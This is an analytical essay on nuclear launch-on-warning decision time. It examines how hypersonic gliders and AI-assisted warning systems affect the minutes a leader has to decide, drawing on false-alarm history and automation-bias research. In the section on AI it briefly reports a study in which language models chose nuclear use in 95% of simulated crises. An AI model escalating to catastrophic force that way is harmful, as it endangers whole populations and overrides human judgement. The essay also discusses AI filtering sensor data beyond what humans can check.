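# Nuclear decision time: hypersonic missiles, launch on warning and human control when AI shapes the warning

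## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision in minutes

A nuclear missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine nearer the coast can arrive in about 15. The United States and Russia keep part of their arsenals ready to launch on satellite and radar warning, before the incoming missiles land, and China appears to be acquiring the same ability. A national leader must decide whether to launch, and in the United States the president alone makes that decision. Decision time is the part of the flight left for this choice after sensors have detected the attack and officers have assessed it and briefed the leader. It ends at the last moment when crews could still carry out an order. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that carry warnings to the leader and orders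 to the crews.

Some critics fear that the leader's choice is becoming a formality. Their argument has four premises:

1. Launching on a warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide.
2. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, and other fast weapons leave them fewer.
3. Artificial intelligence increasingly assembles the picture of the attack that the leader sees.
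4. A person with only minutes cannot test that picture.

If all four hold, whoever or whatever assembles the picture in effect makes the decision, even though a person gives the order. This depends on time being short, because a leader with a day to decide could send the picture back for checking, regardless of how fast the missiles flew or what software had produced it.

### Why a government would fire on a warning

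A government that believes nuclear missiles are on their way can wait for them to land before deciding how to respond, which is called riding out an attack. It can also fire its own missiles before they land, based on sensor evidence, which is called launch on warning. US officials prefer the term "launch under attack", but the two terms have not always been distinguished in the same way. The National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records, found that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both during the Cold War as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" more narrowly, for a launch delayed until someone had confirmed that the attack was real.

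The case for firing early is that some of the weapons and the people giving orders may not survive an enemy's first strike. Silos cannot move, and an enemy knows where they are. In 1959 the MIT professor Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors might give enough warning to fire US missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. Others disliked the idea from the start because nobody can recall a ballistic missile launched on a false alarm. According to one witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara swore that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy held office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

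From the early 1960s, radars gave the United States about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and infrared satellites followed in the early 1970s. According to the National Security Archive, the Carter administration had written a launch-under-attack option into the nuclear war plan by the end of the 1970s. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, objected in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would in any case hit empty Soviet silos, but his superiors disregarded him.

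The second motive was fear for the chain of command. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis describe how planners on both sides came to worry less about losing all their weapons than about a strike on their leaders, which could leave an intact force with nobody to direct it.

### Three national postures

American policy keeps the option of launching on warning without promising to use it. President Reagan signed a directive saying that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners unsure how it would respond. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning while keeping the ability to do it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who can start nuclear war*, the military still stands ready, as it has since the Cold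 War, to launch promptly on word of an incoming attack if the president authorizes it.

Russian practice is harder to document. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet planners at first expected to ride out an attack because their warning systems were too poor for anything else, and moved towards launch on warning as the systems improved. The Archive reads remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 as strong evidence that Russia now has a launch-on-warning posture. The Soviet Union also hedged by deploying Perimeter in 1985, a semi-automatic system of rockets that would broadcast launch orders in flight to the missiles that survived an attack. A leader who trusted Perimeter would, in principle, have less reason to hurry. Russian officials have said that their land-based missiles can be launched within tens of seconds, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Frequently Asked Questions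 about Hair-Trigger Alert* (2015) leaves open whether they exaggerate.

The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese forces says that China is pursuing an "early warning counterstrike" ability similar to launch on warning. According to Korda's (2026) summary, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes, after which large ground radars can probably corroborate it. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles "very likely intended to support" the counterstrike, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The Heritage Foundation cites a December 2024 test, in which Chinese crews fired several long-range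 missiles in quick succession, as a further sign. These are American assessments of capability, and parts of them lack outside support. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the silo fields through commercial satellite images, has not found enough evidence to corroborate the loading.

### From satellite to silo

The American sequence is by far the best documented. Knight-Boyle reconstructs it in *All the King's Weapons* from official documents and interviews with former officials. First, infrared satellites detect the heat of large rocket engines almost as soon as they ignite. Ground stations then pass the data simultaneously to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the Pentagon's war room.

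Crews there have to decide what they are looking at. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a declassified Strategic Command manual from 2011, which may since have been superseded. The manual divides the job into telling real events from noise such as solar glare or the aurora, working out whether an event threatens anyone, and notifying the command centers. According to the manual, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Software already does some of this work. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, list automated threat-assessment algorithms as part of the existing American system.

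Within three minutes of the first sensor reports, the crews must give their commanders a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, spent decades studying and criticizing the launch procedure. A firm judgement takes longer because it requires two-sensor confirmation, in which a physically different kind of sensor, normally ground radar, must detect the same attack. The five main US warning radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, would detect a land-based missile roughly ten minutes after launch.

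Meanwhile, officers convene an emergency conference by secure line. They usually add more senior people as the evidence gets stronger, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably bring in the president at once, possibly well before radar has confirmed anything. Blair reports that in exercises and real alerts over the decade before 2018, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. On some occasions none of them checked in, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

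That commander then briefs the president on the prepared strike options. A military aide carries these in a briefcase called the "football", in a format that one former aide compared to a diner's breakfast menu. The president may pick one, ask for something else if time allows, or do nothing. After picking an option, the president reads out a code from a card to prove identity. The war room turns the choice into an encrypted order of about 150 characters and sends it straight to the launch crews. Knight-Boyle puts this step at one minute, and Blair at a couple of minutes.

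In the missile fields, five two-officer crews oversee each squadron of 50 missiles. They check the order against codes in their safes, enter the plan number, and turn their keys together. Only two crews need to turn their keys to launch the squadron. Blair estimates that as many as 400 missiles could be launched within five minutes of the president's order, and no one could call them back.

### The minutes left for the president

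Adding up these steps gives a rough time budget. The research organization RAND estimated in a 1975 study, which the National Security Archive published, that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The table therefore assumes that the order must come about seven minutes before impact for the missiles to get clear. All times are minutes after the enemy launch, and every entry between launch and impact is an estimate.

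| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites report the launch | 1 | 1 | Estimate; Knight-Boyle has detection "almost instantaneously" |
| Crews give a preliminary assessment | 4 | 4 | Estimate, from Blair's three-minute limit |
| President is on the line and briefed | 6 | 6 | Assumption; the briefing alone can shrink to 30 seconds, according to Blair |
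| Radar confirms and crews reassess | 13 | 6 | Estimate, from radar contact at about minute 10 for a land-based missile; the submarine figure is an assumption |
| Last order that saves the silo missiles | 23 | 8 | Estimate, from RAND's seven minutes |
| Impact | 30 | 15 | Typical flight times |
| **Decision time after the briefing** | **17** | **2** | |
| **Decision time after radar confirmation** | **10** | **2** | |

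The least certain number is the time it takes to find, connect and brief a president, who may be asleep or in a car. Any delay there shortens the time left to decide, which is only two minutes in a submarine attack. The table also shows that in an attack by land-based missiles, a president who waits for radar confirmation before starting to deliberate loses seven of the 17 minutes available. More likely, the president would deliberate while waiting for confirmation, as the information kept changing.

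Decision time also depends on the deadline. The Union of Concerned Scientists allows five minutes from decision to launch, which adds two minutes to every total if it is enough for the missiles to have left their silos. If the submarine's target is Washington, and the concern is losing the president while the silos are safe for the moment, the order only has to leave the building about two minutes before impact. Decision time then grows to seven minutes, during which guards may be rushing the president to a bunker or a helicopter.

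Differences of this kind explain why published figures for the president's share disagree. Blair's "six minutes or less" applies to what he calls high-threat situations, in which the briefing shrinks to half a minute. Ronald Reagan also remembered six minutes. In The Japan Times' *Nuclear strategists call for bold move* (2017), Blair allows "at most 10 minutes" to decide whether to fire America's land-based missiles when 100 Russian land-based missiles are half an hour away. Brown and Lewis quote "at most twelve minutes" from the disarmament group Global Zero, again for Russian land-based missiles. Knight-Boyle reports under ten, but uses a different deadline, the point at which the ability to respond at all comes into doubt. The lowest figure comes from Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, which starts from the same half-hour but leaves the president two or three minutes at best after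 subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles. None of these figures is a measurement, but they all fall between two and twelve minutes, so their differences hardly affect the claim that launch on warning leaves leaders only minutes.

### Pressure to launch, and the freedom to wait

The procedure followed in those minutes matters as much as how many there are. Blair (2007) described it as "going to war by checklist", and in 2018 he said that insiders call it "jamming". He argued that everyone from the warning crews upwards follows a script that expects a prompt nuclear response, so officers wait for the president to choose an option when the president has yet to decide whether to choose one at all. His strongest evidence comes from General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces. Butler said that US policy, on paper, assumed the country could absorb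 the first wave of an attack. The commanders who ran the forces never accepted this, and they built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

Butler was speaking in the 1990s about a system built for the Cold War. Blair maintained in 2018 that jamming was still the norm and that nuclear exercises still featured it. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) deny that launch is the presumptive outcome. They report that officers had rewritten the conference scripts to sound more like a conversation and that training focused less on an all-out attack. Both accounts rest on access that outsiders lack, and both may be right, since a gentler script does not add time to decide.

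No rule requires a president to launch, and the deadline applies only to weapons that might not survive the attack. Blair estimates that American submarines at sea can wait months for orders. Bombers can take off and come back. Even for missiles in silos, the pressure depends on the size of the attack, because hundreds would remain if only a few were in danger. Chambers and colleagues think the urgency would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely improbable.

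Command is the harder case because a president who doubts that communications will hold, or who expects to be dead in ten minutes, has a reason to order a launch immediately even though the submarines are safe. A strike on Washington from close range would raise that doubt most sharply and leave the least time to think.

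## Do hypersonic missiles shorten the time to decide?

Much of the alarm about hypersonic weapons is about how little time they would leave leaders to decide. In *Speed Over Certainty*, an article for the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, Carrey warns that leaders who once had about half an hour's warning could soon have less than ten minutes. Claims like this often combine three separate ideas: that the missile arrives sooner, that the defender detects it later, and that the defender cannot tell where it is going or what it carries. The evidence is against a much shorter flight time between continents. The case is stronger for later detection, at least by radar, and for uncertainty about the target.

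### How a glide vehicle flies

Ballistic missiles have flown at hypersonic speeds for more than half a century, as the Union of Concerned Scientists noted in *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race*. A glide vehicle follows a different path. A rocket boosts it out of the atmosphere, as it would a ballistic warhead, and the vehicle coasts for a while under gravity alone. But it re-enters the atmosphere earlier, pulls out of its fall, and glides at about 50 km, sinking gradually, until it dives at the target.

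This path is shorter than a high arc through space, but the air slows the vehicle along most of it. Re-entry and pull-up alone cost 10 to 20% of its speed, according to Tracy, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator*. After that the vehicle needs lift to stay up, and lift always brings drag. Engineers call the exchange rate the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. In a steady glide the vehicle decelerates at roughly

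(g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D)

where g is gravity, v is speed and r is the distance to the Earth's center. The term v²/r is the help the vehicle gets from moving fast around a curved planet. With an L/D of 2.6, the deceleration is about 1.6 metres per second squared at 6 km/s and twice that at 3 km/s, so the vehicle loses speed faster as it slows down.

### Flight time between continents

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares the flight times of a hypersonic glider and a ballistic warhead. The modeled glider is based on HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. Its lift-to-drag ratio is 2.6, which *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015) estimated from those flights. For a fair comparison, the glider and the warhead each have a mass of one tonne and launch on the same booster. The target is 8,100 km away, roughly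 the distance from western Russia to the eastern United States.

The glider begins gliding ten minutes after launch, when it is 3,100 km along its route and travelling at 6.1 km/s. It arrives about 25 minutes after launch, five minutes before a ballistic missile on the usual arc. But a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path, arrives before the glider because it also takes a short route and spends most of it above the atmosphere. A country willing to give up some range or payload could therefore save those five minutes without building a glider.

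Tracy and Wright also traced one source of the belief that gliders halve the flight time. In 2019 the head of Strategic Command told senators that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon could take half as long, "depending on where it is launched from". The hypersonic weapon in that comparison is launched from much closer to the United States, and a ballistic missile fired from the same place would arrive just as quickly.

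Michael White, then the Pentagon's director for hypersonics, accepted critics' calculations of intercontinental flight times in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021), but said timing was "not the relevant metric". He argued that maneuverability matters more because it lets a glider get past missile defenses. He added that the American programs were for conventional strikes at shorter range, where the existing alternatives are bombers and cruise missiles.

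Other critics objected that the data came from HTV-2, which was a decade old, had never completed a full test flight, and looked little like the newer designs. One defense official suspected that Russia and China understood the value of hypersonic weapons better than two scientists without access to classified data. Tracy replied that "'Just trust me' is a scientifically uninteresting statement" and that he had seen no evidence that the new designs were much better.

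A rough calculation suggests that the age of the data matters little for timing. A glider with no drag, starting its glide at the same point and speed as the one in the model, would cover the remaining 5,000 km in just under 14 minutes and land about 24 minutes after launch. If it also lost no speed in the pull-up, it would land after about 22 minutes. No secret improvement in aerodynamics could bring that down to ten. The newer American glider may even be less aerodynamically efficient, since Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, give its lift-to-drag ratio as about 2.2.

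The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also concludes that a glider would not travel faster than a ballistic warhead. Tracy and Wright did much of the public modelling, so the best support for their conclusion is probably the agreement of White, who had access to the classified data.

### What the satellites would see

A hypersonic missile that flew no faster than a ballistic missile could still shorten warning time if satellites failed to detect it. Tracy and Wright think this is unlikely. Gliders are launched on the same large rockets as ballistic missiles, so infrared satellites would detect the launch. They could also detect heat from the glide, when air heats the vehicle's surface to well over 1,000°C. Tracy and Wright calculated that the older American satellites, the Defense Support Program (DSP), would detect a glider for the first 19 minutes of a glide that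 began at 6 km/s. The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) would detect it for nearly the whole glide.

Later work casts doubt on the 19-minute figure. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, simulated the airflow in detail and found that Tracy and Wright had tilted the vehicle at the wrong angle and used a formula that overstated the heating. In the band that DSP detects, Candler and Leyva estimated the glider's brightness at 3 to 5 kilowatts per steradian (a unit of solid angle), compared with Tracy and Wright's 43. That is below the roughly 20 that DSP needs for detection. In the wider SBIRS band, they estimated 22 to 29 instead of 370, which is still well above the estimated detection threshold of 6.

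In a reply with the same title, *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission* (2023), Tracy and Wright welcomed the new data but based their argument on SBIRS. They said the corrections barely affect flight times. They also cited an earlier simulation by another team, in which the glider was about five times brighter than in Candler and Leyva's under similar conditions. A difference in altitude explains only part of that gap. The real brightness is uncertain, but both sides expect SBIRS to detect a fast glider. Neither doubts that satellites would detect the launch, which is when the time to decide begins.

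It is harder to predict where the glider will land, because it can turn. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, computers can project its path to the point of impact. Tracy and Wright calculated that by the time a glider became too dim for SBIRS to detect, it could go only about 200 km further to either side, which leaves an area the size of Pennsylvania under threat. But that limit applies only late in the flight. A president deciding ten or fifteen minutes after launch might not know whether the glider was heading for the missile fields or for Washington, because it would still have most of its turning ability.

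The Pentagon wants to track hypersonic gliders with a layer of low-orbit infrared satellites. Each satellite would pass its tracking data to the next as a glider moved between their fields of view (Law, 2023). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was still developing systems to track and intercept gliders in May 2026, including the Golden Dome missile shield. Better tracking would show where a glider is and how it is turning, but it could not predict the glider's next turn.

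### Late confirmation by radar

Ground radar detects low-flying missiles late because the curve of the Earth hides them. Sayler (2024), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, a report for Congress, argues that this delay "compresses the timeline for decisionmakers". The amount of time lost depends on the missile's height and speed. A radar can see an object at height h out to a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Near the end of an 8,100 km flight, the modelled glider is about 40 km up and moving at about 4 km/s. It comes into view about 700 km away, three minutes before impact.

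The table compares this with ballistic missiles fired over the same distance. The figures are illustrative, calculated for a smooth Earth and a single radar beside the target with a clear view to the horizon. Those for the depressed trajectory are based on a speed of 7.2 km/s when the engine stops.

| | Ballistic, usual arc | Ballistic, depressed trajectory | Glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | Under 25 min | 25 min |
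| Height when radar first sees it | 1,260 km | 210 km | 40 km |
| Distance from target at that moment | 3,700 km | 1,600 km | 700 km |
| Average speed over the ground from there | 4.8 km/s | 6.9 km/s | 4 km/s |
| **Radar warning before impact** | **13 min** | **4 min** | **3 min** |

The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) quotes a similar RAND estimate that, for missiles with a range of 3,000 km, radar would give about 12 minutes of warning for a ballistic warhead and 6 for a glider. The gap is narrower at this range, probably because shorter-range gliders are slower and take longer to cross the stretch that the radar covers.

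These minutes matter because the United States normally relies on radar as the second sensor to confirm an attack. In the time budget for a land-based attack, the president must order a launch at least seven minutes before impact to save the silo missiles. For a glider that lands at minute 25, that deadline is minute 18. A president whose briefing ends at minute 6 would have 12 minutes to decide, compared with 17 for an ordinary missile. The radar in this example would detect an ordinary missile about six minutes before its deadline, but would not detect the glider until minute 22, four minutes after the deadline. Any decision to launch in time would therefore rest on infrared satellites alone. The planned tracking satellites would not fully replace the radar because they, like the infrared satellites, detect heat.

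Hypersonic missiles can shorten the time to decide, mostly because they fly low and are detected later. Their speed has little to do with it, and a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory has nearly the same effect.

The real American radars would do better than the one in the table. Several are well forward and would detect a glider much earlier if it passed within a few hundred kilometres of them. A glider could fly around a radar's search area, as White suggested, but Wright and Tracy found that turning in mid-flight can greatly reduce its speed and range. China has reportedly tested another way to avoid the radars, a glider that a rocket first carries into orbit. Experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say such a weapon could come over the South Pole, away from sensors that cover the northern approaches.

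### Where minutes are short already

Few gliders can cross an ocean today. The Congressional Research Service lists one intercontinental model in service, Russia's nuclear-armed Avangard. Russia announced the first two in 2019, and some analysts expect it to deploy only a small number. China's DF-17 has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km. Cook (2026), in *How US hypersonic missile program compares to Russia, China as deal struck*, reports that the United States had no operational hypersonic weapon in late October 2026, though the Air Force had just ordered an air-launched glider. The Congressional Research Service reported in *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* that an Army unit was also due to receive its first Dark Eagle missiles. Newdick (2026), in *Russia's Zircon May Not Be A Hypersonic Cruise Missile After All*, questions whether Zircon, one of Russia's best-known hypersonic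 weapons, is the hypersonic cruise missile Russia says it is.

The shortest warnings come from missiles fired nearby. At an average of 5 km/s, a missile covers 2,000 km in less than seven minutes whether it glides or not. A submarine off the coast could pose this threat with an ordinary ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory. The flatter path shortens the warning further, but distance matters more. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that ballistic missiles arrive sooner than gliders even at these shorter ranges, though by a smaller margin than at longer ones.

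Neighbouring nuclear states always have this problem. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 km apart, so a ballistic missile or a hypersonic glider would arrive within minutes. A glider flying at 40 km would be visible to a radar at the target for nearly the whole flight, so its low path would hide it only briefly. RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017) warned that the spread of these weapons would give nations "an incentive to become trigger-happy". India and Pakistan have had that incentive for as long as they have had ballistic missiles. Trevithick (2026), in *First Look At Hypersonic Boost-Glide Vehicle Just Tested By South Korea*, sees a hypersonic arms race beginning on the Korean peninsula, where the North has nuclear weapons, but the short distances there already left little time to decide.

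For strikes on a capital or a command post, the time a glider saves depends on the weapon it replaces. It saves no time over a ballistic missile from a nearby submarine, but it does over a subsonic cruise missile or a bomber. According to Breaking Defense, hypersonic weapons can cut a strike from two hours or more to 10 to 20 minutes, and they are harder to shoot down. A government that had counted on those hours to move its leaders would lose that time. A ballistic missile could have the same effect, but only a glider would also keep its target unclear for most of the flight.

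Any missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, hypersonic or not, creates uncertainty about which one it is carrying. The Union of Concerned Scientists considered many Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons potentially able to carry either. The United States returned to long-range gliders in the early 2000s, after dropping earlier projects, partly because their path looks different from that of a nuclear ballistic missile, so other countries would be less likely to mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. This works only if no country puts nuclear warheads on gliders, and Russia has done so. The United States intends all its gliders to be conventional, but a Chinese officer watching one approach a command post would have only that policy to go on, and perhaps 15 minutes to decide whether to believe it.

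## Does an AI-shaped warning picture make the decision?

Computers have helped to assemble the American warning picture since the 1950s, and officers still interpret it before it reaches the president. The critics' third premise, that AI increasingly assembles the picture, therefore partly describes a long-standing practice and partly predicts a future one. Their fourth premise, that a person with only minutes cannot test the picture, is too strong, because people have rejected false warnings within minutes several times. They could usually do so because they had access to evidence the fault had not affected. The main danger of AI is that it could leave people without such independent evidence.

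### What is in service and what is planned

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces automated warning back to SAGE, an early air defense network whose computers processed radar data. The first missile warning radars filtered clutter from their own returns, and by the 1970s satellite systems could pick out a missile's infrared signature from the background. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's systems as still semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and people judging whether they are a threat.

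Whether the United States already uses AI for early warning depends on the definition. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) said that the country uses "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, to fuse early-warning data from several command centers. They thought the military was probably exploring machine learning, in which a model finds its own patterns in training data. But much of the equipment is too old to run such models.

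In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, invited bids for a more ambitious system, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, and display them within five seconds of the data arriving, or preferably two. The alerts could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or straight into automated workflows. The request for prototypes doesn't mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the system in missile defense, where operators must quickly decide how to use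 scarce interceptors. But a picture of missile threats built for missile defense could easily end up being used for nuclear warning too.

The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, but did not say that they produce its attack assessments. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Neither account shows a machine-learning model producing the assessment that a president would hear.

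Even less is public about other countries. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is some evidence of restraint, though a government would be unlikely to publicize its most secret projects.

### Launching, recommending and filtering

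AI could launch missiles itself, recommend a response to the leader, or filter and combine the data that people use to decide. Most public alarm is about AI launching missiles itself. A widely reported study from King's College London found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The AI Frontiers commentary replies that no leader would hand a machine the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgement.

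However, a system that only displays information can gradually begin to give advice. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes how in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). A president today would consult a binder of strike options. A tablet could show the same pages, then add links to databases, then information the president seems to want but has not asked for, and finally recommended actions. Long thinks each step may be reasonable but probably adds risk.

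The critics' argument does not depend on any of this, because it concerns AI that filters and fuses data. A leader's self-confidence offers little protection there, since even a president willing to overrule a recommendation cannot reverse the removal of a radar return that nobody in the room knows about.

Suppose software discards some radar returns as noise, merges the rest into a single track, and labels it an attack with 97% confidence. The officer who receives it sees none of the discarded data. The label looks like a measurement, but it depends on the model's training data and how well that data matches current conditions. The officer may then tell the president only that "we have high confidence". The president could still ask what the software left out, but in a submarine attack there may be two minutes to ask, find someone who knows, and understand the answer.

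Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns of "false confidence" of this kind. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is less worried about the formal command system than about the information that feeds it. Conventional sensors, intelligence databases and language models used for ordinary analysis can all influence the warning picture, and an error in one may spread through the others. Leaders might not know that AI had been involved, and in a crisis there may be no time to find out. He therefore wants officials to map these influences beforehand and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. He offers no case in which this has misled a nuclear commander. He also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to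 put AI directly into its command systems, which fits the workshop's account only if programmed rules do not count as AI.

### Meaningful human control

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) tries to set out what a person would need in order to do more than sign off on a decision. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it distinguishes real supervision from pressing a button on cue. The paper extends it to software that only informs or advises. Under the paper's test, decision-makers must be able to check the system's description of the situation, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and reject them.

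They give three reasons why a good test record does not remove the need to check. A system that is accurate on average can still be wrong in a particular case. Researchers can trick image-recognition models with inputs that would not fool a person, and a warning model may have similar weaknesses. The model's reasoning is also often opaque, so finding out why it raised an alarm takes time. Checking may therefore take as much time as the software saved, or more.

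Their other case is Israel's reported use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told *+972 Magazine* that the system produced targets faster than officers could review them, and that commanders rewarded output. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, although no incoming missile forced that pace. The case rests on journalism and concerns a different kind of decision, but it shows how an organization can keep a person in the process while leaving them almost nothing to do.

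Amoroso and colleagues propose slowing down the most consequential decision points, making clear who is responsible for what, and training operators to be skeptical. This seems more promising for warning crews, who work with the system every day, than for a president who may see its output for the first time during an attack.

### Why the second sensor matters

Two-sensor confirmation is the main existing protection against a convincing but false warning picture. A hypothetical calculation shows why a second sensor matters. Suppose a real attack is under way during one in every 10,000 checks, and a satellite system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. In a million checks, the system would detect 99 of 100 real attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

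If a radar also detects 99% of attacks, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and makes errors independently of the satellite, it confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks and only ten of the 1,000 false alarms. An alarm from both sensors is then real 91% of the time.

The second sensor's value as a check depends on that independence. If one model processes both feeds, a mistake about the satellite data may affect how it reads the radar. The table shows the effect of automatically repeating some of the first sensor's false alarms in the second confirmation, assuming the radar wrongly confirms 1% of the rest.

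| Share of first-sensor false alarms automatically repeated | Chance that a twice-confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

A small overlap does most of the damage. The officer would still see two confirmations in every row.

The same numbers show why a confidence score can mislead. If engineers tested the satellite system on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, 99.9% of its alarms would be correct, and a screen might display 99.9% confidence. In the example, where attacks are rare, only 9% of its alarms are real. The true rate of attack is unknown and probably far below one check in 10,000 in peacetime. At one in a million, the chance of a real attack would be only 9% even if two independent sensors both raised the alarm. In a severe crisis the chance would be higher, but nobody can say by how much.

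A glider that radar detects too late for confirmation would leave the president with only the first alarm to go on.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American command posts saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and rejected the alarm in about six minutes. According to Hays, the emergency conference never reached the stage where commanders treat an attack as real.

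In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning of an attack. This time the number of missiles on the screens kept changing, different command posts saw different things, and the sensors again detected nothing. Officers dismissed the warning within minutes, but bomber crews had already started their engines.

The Soviet case of September 1983 was harder because the error came from the satellites themselves, which registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches, first one and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. He reported a false alarm after about five minutes, but he wasn't sure he was right until no missiles landed.

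In January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rise off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying scientific instruments, and Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the crews. The alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers could see, by most accounts about eight minutes after launch, that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

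In 1979 and 1980, people checked the warning displays against the raw sensor data. Petrov doubted his warning mainly because it didn't fit his idea of how a war would begin, and the Russian crews in 1995 watched a trajectory that became clearer over time. Better software might well have caught the two American errors sooner by making the same comparison between displays and data. It might also have learned to recognize sunlight on clouds, if its training data included enough examples. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate. As Agahi points out, deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

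These doubts took roughly five to eight minutes to settle. That would fit within the 17 minutes estimated earlier for an attack by land-based missiles, but not the two minutes estimated for one from a nearby submarine.

### What experiments show about people under pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a classic experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students using it missed the problem about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

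The missed problems are the more worrying result for nuclear warning. The students stopped looking at the gauges even though they could see all of them, and officers who receive filtered data may have no such readings to check. But the task was unfamiliar to the students, and trained warning crews might do better.

In an online survey about security decisions, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A president with just enough experience of AI to be impressed by it may therefore be the most worrying case, though the survey had none of the pressure of a real attack.

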